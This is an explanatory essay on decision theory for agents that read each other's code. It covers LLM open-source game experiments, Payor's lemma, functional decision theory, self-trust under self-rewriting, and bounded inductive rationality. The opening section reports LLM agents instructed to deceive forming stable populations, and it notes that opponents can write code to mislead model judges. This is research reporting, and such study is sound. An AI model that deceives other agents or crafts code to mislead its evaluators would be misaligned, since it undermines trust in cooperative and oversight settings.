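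Language models can reason about code less formally, by reading it and judging what it will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) cite the work of Barasz and Critch and their colleagues, but their players are language models that write programs for one another to read. They first tested whether models could understand such programs. Given one of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a model had to predict whether the strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the comments and class names were missing, and 84.2% of the time when random strings replaced every name in the code.

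In the main experiment, two agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, then rewrote them after seeing each other's code and the results, repeating this process ten times. The programs inspected their opponent's code much less after the first round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards variants of tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner modelled how a mixed population would evolve, either agents told to avoid deception or agents told to deceive could form a stable population. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid, agents told only to maximise their payoff displaced both of these groups.

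This work keeps the setting that the proof-based researchers studied but drops the proofs. FairBot is safe from exploitation because a sound proof is never wrong, but a language model that misjudges about one program in eight lacks that protection. Newer models would presumably make fewer mistakes, but an opponent can also write code to mislead them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used no formal verification, and they leave open whether programs written by language models could meet machine-checked guarantees.

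### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem fails for agents with probabilistic beliefs. This removes the obstacle to self-trust, but it also removes the argument that two FairBots would cooperate, which was a more basic problem for researchers who wanted mutual cooperation between such agents. In *Comparing Payor and Loeb*, Demski adds that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile. Whether an agent cooperates can depend on whether it reasons in PA or in PA+1, although someone who is almost sure that both systems are sound should hardly care about the difference.

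Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem*, describes an alternative based on a lemma by James Payor. Take a group of agents and let E be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates". Each agent cooperates if PA proves "if E is provable, then E". The argument that they all cooperate goes as follows:

1. If E is true, then "if E is provable, then E" is true as well, because a conditional with a true conclusion is true.
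2. So if PA proves E, PA also proves "if E is provable, then E".
3. By their code, all the agents then cooperate. PA can follow this reasoning, so it has now proved "if E is provable, then E".
4. This is exactly the statement that the agents were looking for. PA can confirm that it has a proof, so it proves that they all cooperate.

By Critch's count, this takes about six lines of logic, against about eighteen for an argument that begins by proving Löb's theorem.

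The shorter argument also seems to suit probabilities better, because it doesn't require a reasoner to know its own beliefs exactly, as the proof of Löb's theorem does. Step 2 needs only the rule that if one statement provably implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. Demski (2023) proposed a version along these lines in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*, but asked whether it was too good to be true and invited readers to check the math.

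Simply replacing "provable" with "at least 90% probable" makes the agent exploitable. Suppose its opponent always defects. The agent gives E a probability near zero, and it knows that it does. The statement "if I give E at least 90%, then E" has a false premise, so the agent is nearly certain of it and cooperates with the defector. In the original version, Löb's theorem prevents this, because E is false and PA cannot prove it. The probabilistic agent is exploitable because it can easily be sure that it doesn't believe something, the same ability that got it past the Löbian obstacle.

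Yudhister Kumar claimed in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor’s Lemma* (2023) that a probabilistic version of the lemma holds in the logic Christiano had developed a decade earlier. A later note on the post calls its framing "somewhat confused", though Kumar stands by some of the intuitions. The wiki entry *Payor’s Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes what the probabilistic version would provide "if it works out". The probabilistic version is therefore not yet established, unlike the proof-based result.

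### The decision as the output of a computation

In 2009, Dai had asked, for each output a program could return, what would follow if the program returned it. Yudkowsky and Soares made this question the basis of functional decision theory, which they published in 2017. They argued that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best result. An agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy therefore cooperates, because the copy computes the same function. The predictor in Newcomb's problem also computes that function, so the agent takes only one box.

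Yudkowsky and Soares kept the question that proof-based agents were meant to answer but dropped proof search. The formal version of functional decision theory uses a graph like that of causal decision theory, except that the agent sets the value of a node for its decision function instead of a node for its physical action. Such graphs are still difficult to build, as Soares and Fallenstein had found, and a complete version would need an account of logical counterfactuals, which Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged they lacked.

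### When an agent can trust its later decisions

Researchers also kept studying self-trust after they moved away from proofs. For instance, an agent that uses causal decision theory and expects to face Newcomb's problem would prefer to rewrite itself to take one box. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues look for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would not prefer to rewrite itself.

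Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses a whole policy at once, before it has observed anything. For every policy that includes rewriting the agent, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no rewriting. For example, a robot could pretend to alter its circuits with a soldering iron, and from then on act as the altered robot would have acted. The theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. The agent therefore never strictly prefers a policy that rewrites it.

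Some fairness assumption is unavoidable, since a world that punished agents for staying as they are would give any agent a reason to change. But the assumption excludes a lot. Demski and colleagues explain fairness as the idea that an agent shouldn't suffer for the details of how it thinks, which rules out cases like the troll under the bridge, who punishes an agent for those details.

Demski and colleagues call the result "not very satisfying". The agent settles everything it will ever do in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision. A capable agent can't plan every response in advance and has to think again when a new situation comes up. They want an agent that trusts its later self without being able to predict what that self will do, as one might trust a good chess player without knowing the next move.

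They therefore turn to an agent that chooses each response separately, but this agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second try, and asks again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it probably pressed red the first time, it presses red again and gets $5. Such an agent would gain by rewriting itself to choose a whole policy. A second theorem assumes that such cases never arise, but then the agent's trust in itself comes from an assumption that its decisions are good.

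A third theorem comes closer to the goal because the agent knows only that its later self will choose the action with the highest expected utility, not which action that is. The theorem assumes strong conditions. Each rewrite may change only one response, and the agent must be able to value its later choice as accurately as if it knew what that choice would be.

All three theorems also assume a well-behaved prior, which an agent that is still working out mathematical facts doesn't have. Demski and colleagues would like such an agent to use what it has worked out unless it has a reason to ignore it. Their example is a version of counterfactual mugging in which the predictor asks for $10 if a coin lands heads, and gives $100 on tails if it predicts the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only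 what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them and pay when the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over every series of tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay regardless. Nobody has yet shown how to get this behaviour when the agent learns from a calculation instead of tosses. Soto and Demski constructed one updateless agent from a logical inductor in 2023, but Demski and colleagues call it "not a very good one".

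### Choosing without a value for the action not taken

Most of the difficulties with proof-based agents and logical inductors came from having to assign values to actions the agent never takes. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids this by defining a reward only for the option the agent takes. The agent faces an endless series of choices, each with a reward between 0 and 1.

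In each round, the agent picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. It can consult a list of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a certain reward for taking it. The hypotheses might be all the programs that run within some time limit. The agent is rational, by this standard, if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
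- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if, over those tests, the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

The repeated five-and-ten problem, in which the 5 yields 0.5 and the 10 yields 1, shows how the conditions work together. One hypothesis always recommends the 10 and predicts a reward of 1. Whenever the agent tests this hypothesis, the prediction is correct, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some point on, the agent must therefore estimate its own reward at 1 or more. Since it must not overestimate, it has to get 1 on average, which it can do only by taking the 10 almost every time. Unlike the agent that Garrabrant's rich trader misled, this one cannot keep dismissing an action without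 trying it.

The same reasoning applies to bets on remote digits of pi. Suppose that in round *t* the agent can take a sure payment or a bet that pays the 2^t-th binary digit of pi. If nobody can predict those digits with the computing time available, a hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 1/2 will do better than it promises. The agent therefore learns, without proving anything about the digit, to take the bet when the sure payment is below 1/2 and to refuse it when the payment is above 1/2.

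Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. In each round the hypotheses bid for control, and none may bid more than its wealth. The winner chooses the option, pays the reward it promised and collects the reward that results, so a hypothesis that promises too much goes broke. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so that it can always be tested again. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and a second theorem shows that some extra time is necessary.

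Other results concern problems in which the environment responds to the agent. In one example, the first option gives a certain reward of 1/2, and the second gives 1 only if the agent's program chooses the first. An agent that knew every logical consequence of its beliefs would know its own choice and would then prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. The new agent learns to take the 1/2, and it learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. When two of these agents play each other, they can settle on any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this includes mutual cooperation, even though each agent values only its reward in the current round.

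The theorem permits cooperation but doesn't ensure it. Two of these agents could instead settle on a pattern barely better than constant defection, whereas two FairBots with large enough limits are certain to cooperate the first time they meet. The other guarantees also hold only in the long run. Under Oesterheld and colleagues' example allowance, the tenth hypothesis on the list would need more than 10^43 rounds to receive a total of 1, although it could earn money sooner by winning cheap auctions. An agent that must keep testing attractive promises is also badly suited to choices where one mistake is fatal. Dropping the untaken action's value avoids a puzzle that nobody had solved, but it leaves the theory without any claim about what the agent should do the first time.

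### Learning from experience or from logic

In 2019, Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who studies learning agents, discussed whether a theory ought to cover the first time at all. Kosoy asks which guarantees an algorithm can meet, and above all how much less reward it will get than some ideal agent. She argued that researchers can only guess how an intelligent agent works inside, but should be able to state what it achieves. Good prediction demonstrably helps an agent get more reward. She knew of no comparable demonstration for logic and was not convinced that there was one.

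Demski answered that an agent can gain experience by thinking. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can work through many possible games in their head and then play their first real game well. Time to think, rather than a shortage of games, then limits the player. An agent that learns from calculations in this way has had many tries before its first try in the world. Demski thought agents could handle a single encounter with another agent whose code they know in this way, and he wanted a theory that described it.

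Kosoy replied that the agent has to learn the rules of chess from something, and that leaving out this training can produce questions that make no sense. But she also had a way to capture much of what Demski wanted, in which a learning agent is connected to a computer on which it can run any program. The agent learns from experience that some part of the world behaves like a short program that takes a long time to run. This program is too slow to use when the agent has to act quickly, but in its spare time the agent can discover that a longer program gives the same answers much faster. It then learns the longer program by calculation, without the enormous amount of experience it would have needed to learn it directly.

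Kosoy and Demski both accept that an agent can learn from calculations before it acts, so Kosoy's demand for guarantees doesn't rule out what Demski wanted. They still disagree about whether formal logic has any special part in this. Kosoy thought it didn't. She credited logical induction with moving her own work towards hypotheses that describe only part of the world, but she didn't think logic was the important part of it. For agents that can read each other's code, she preferred to study a population of learners who meet in pairs and gradually learn to reason about programs. She called the model in which the agents try to prove theorems "poorly motivated". Demski was less sure which guarantee to ask for. He used logic to find out, because people seem able to judge how plausible an unproved mathematical statement is, and a theory of intelligence should explain how.

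Later work gives some support to both Kosoy and Demski. The agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment are close to the learners Kosoy described, and they dealt with each other's programs without proving anything. But they could do so the first time they saw a program only because the underlying model had already learned a great deal about code, which is closer to Demski's picture of an agent prepared in advance.

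### Who still works on these problems

Largely different researchers now work on the two halves of the old programme. University groups with no commitment to proof-based decision theory now study programs that read each other's code. Duclaux and most of the others on the 2026 paper work in Zürich, Tübingen, Oxford and Toronto, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner are at the University of Washington. *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026) cites the papers on cooperation by proof alongside Oesterheld's, and its acknowledgements thank a computer scientist in Groningen for introducing its authors to computational game theory. A. M. Berns has written a Lean library that checks the original results of Barasz and colleagues, without limits on proof length.

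A smaller group of researchers, including Demski, still works on self-trust and updateless choice. The most recent proposals draw on unpublished work by Eisenstat, who has modified logical induction so that its changes of belief look like ordinary Bayesian updating. That would give an updateless agent something like a prior to return to. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further conditions would be enough for a realistic theorem about self-trust, but they describe these ideas as preliminary.

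Logical induction is now also used to describe how limited minds work. In a recent project that Richard Ngo mentored, a researcher reinterprets Garrabrant's five-and-ten example. If the order in which an inductor considers its traders makes an agent take the 5 forever, the agent can be said to prefer the 5, and the utility function that ranks the 10 higher isn't its own. This reading helps to describe agents, but it doesn't help a designer who wants the agent to take the 10. The same researcher concedes that logical inductors are hopelessly slow and, unlike many idealised objects in mathematics, hard to approximate.
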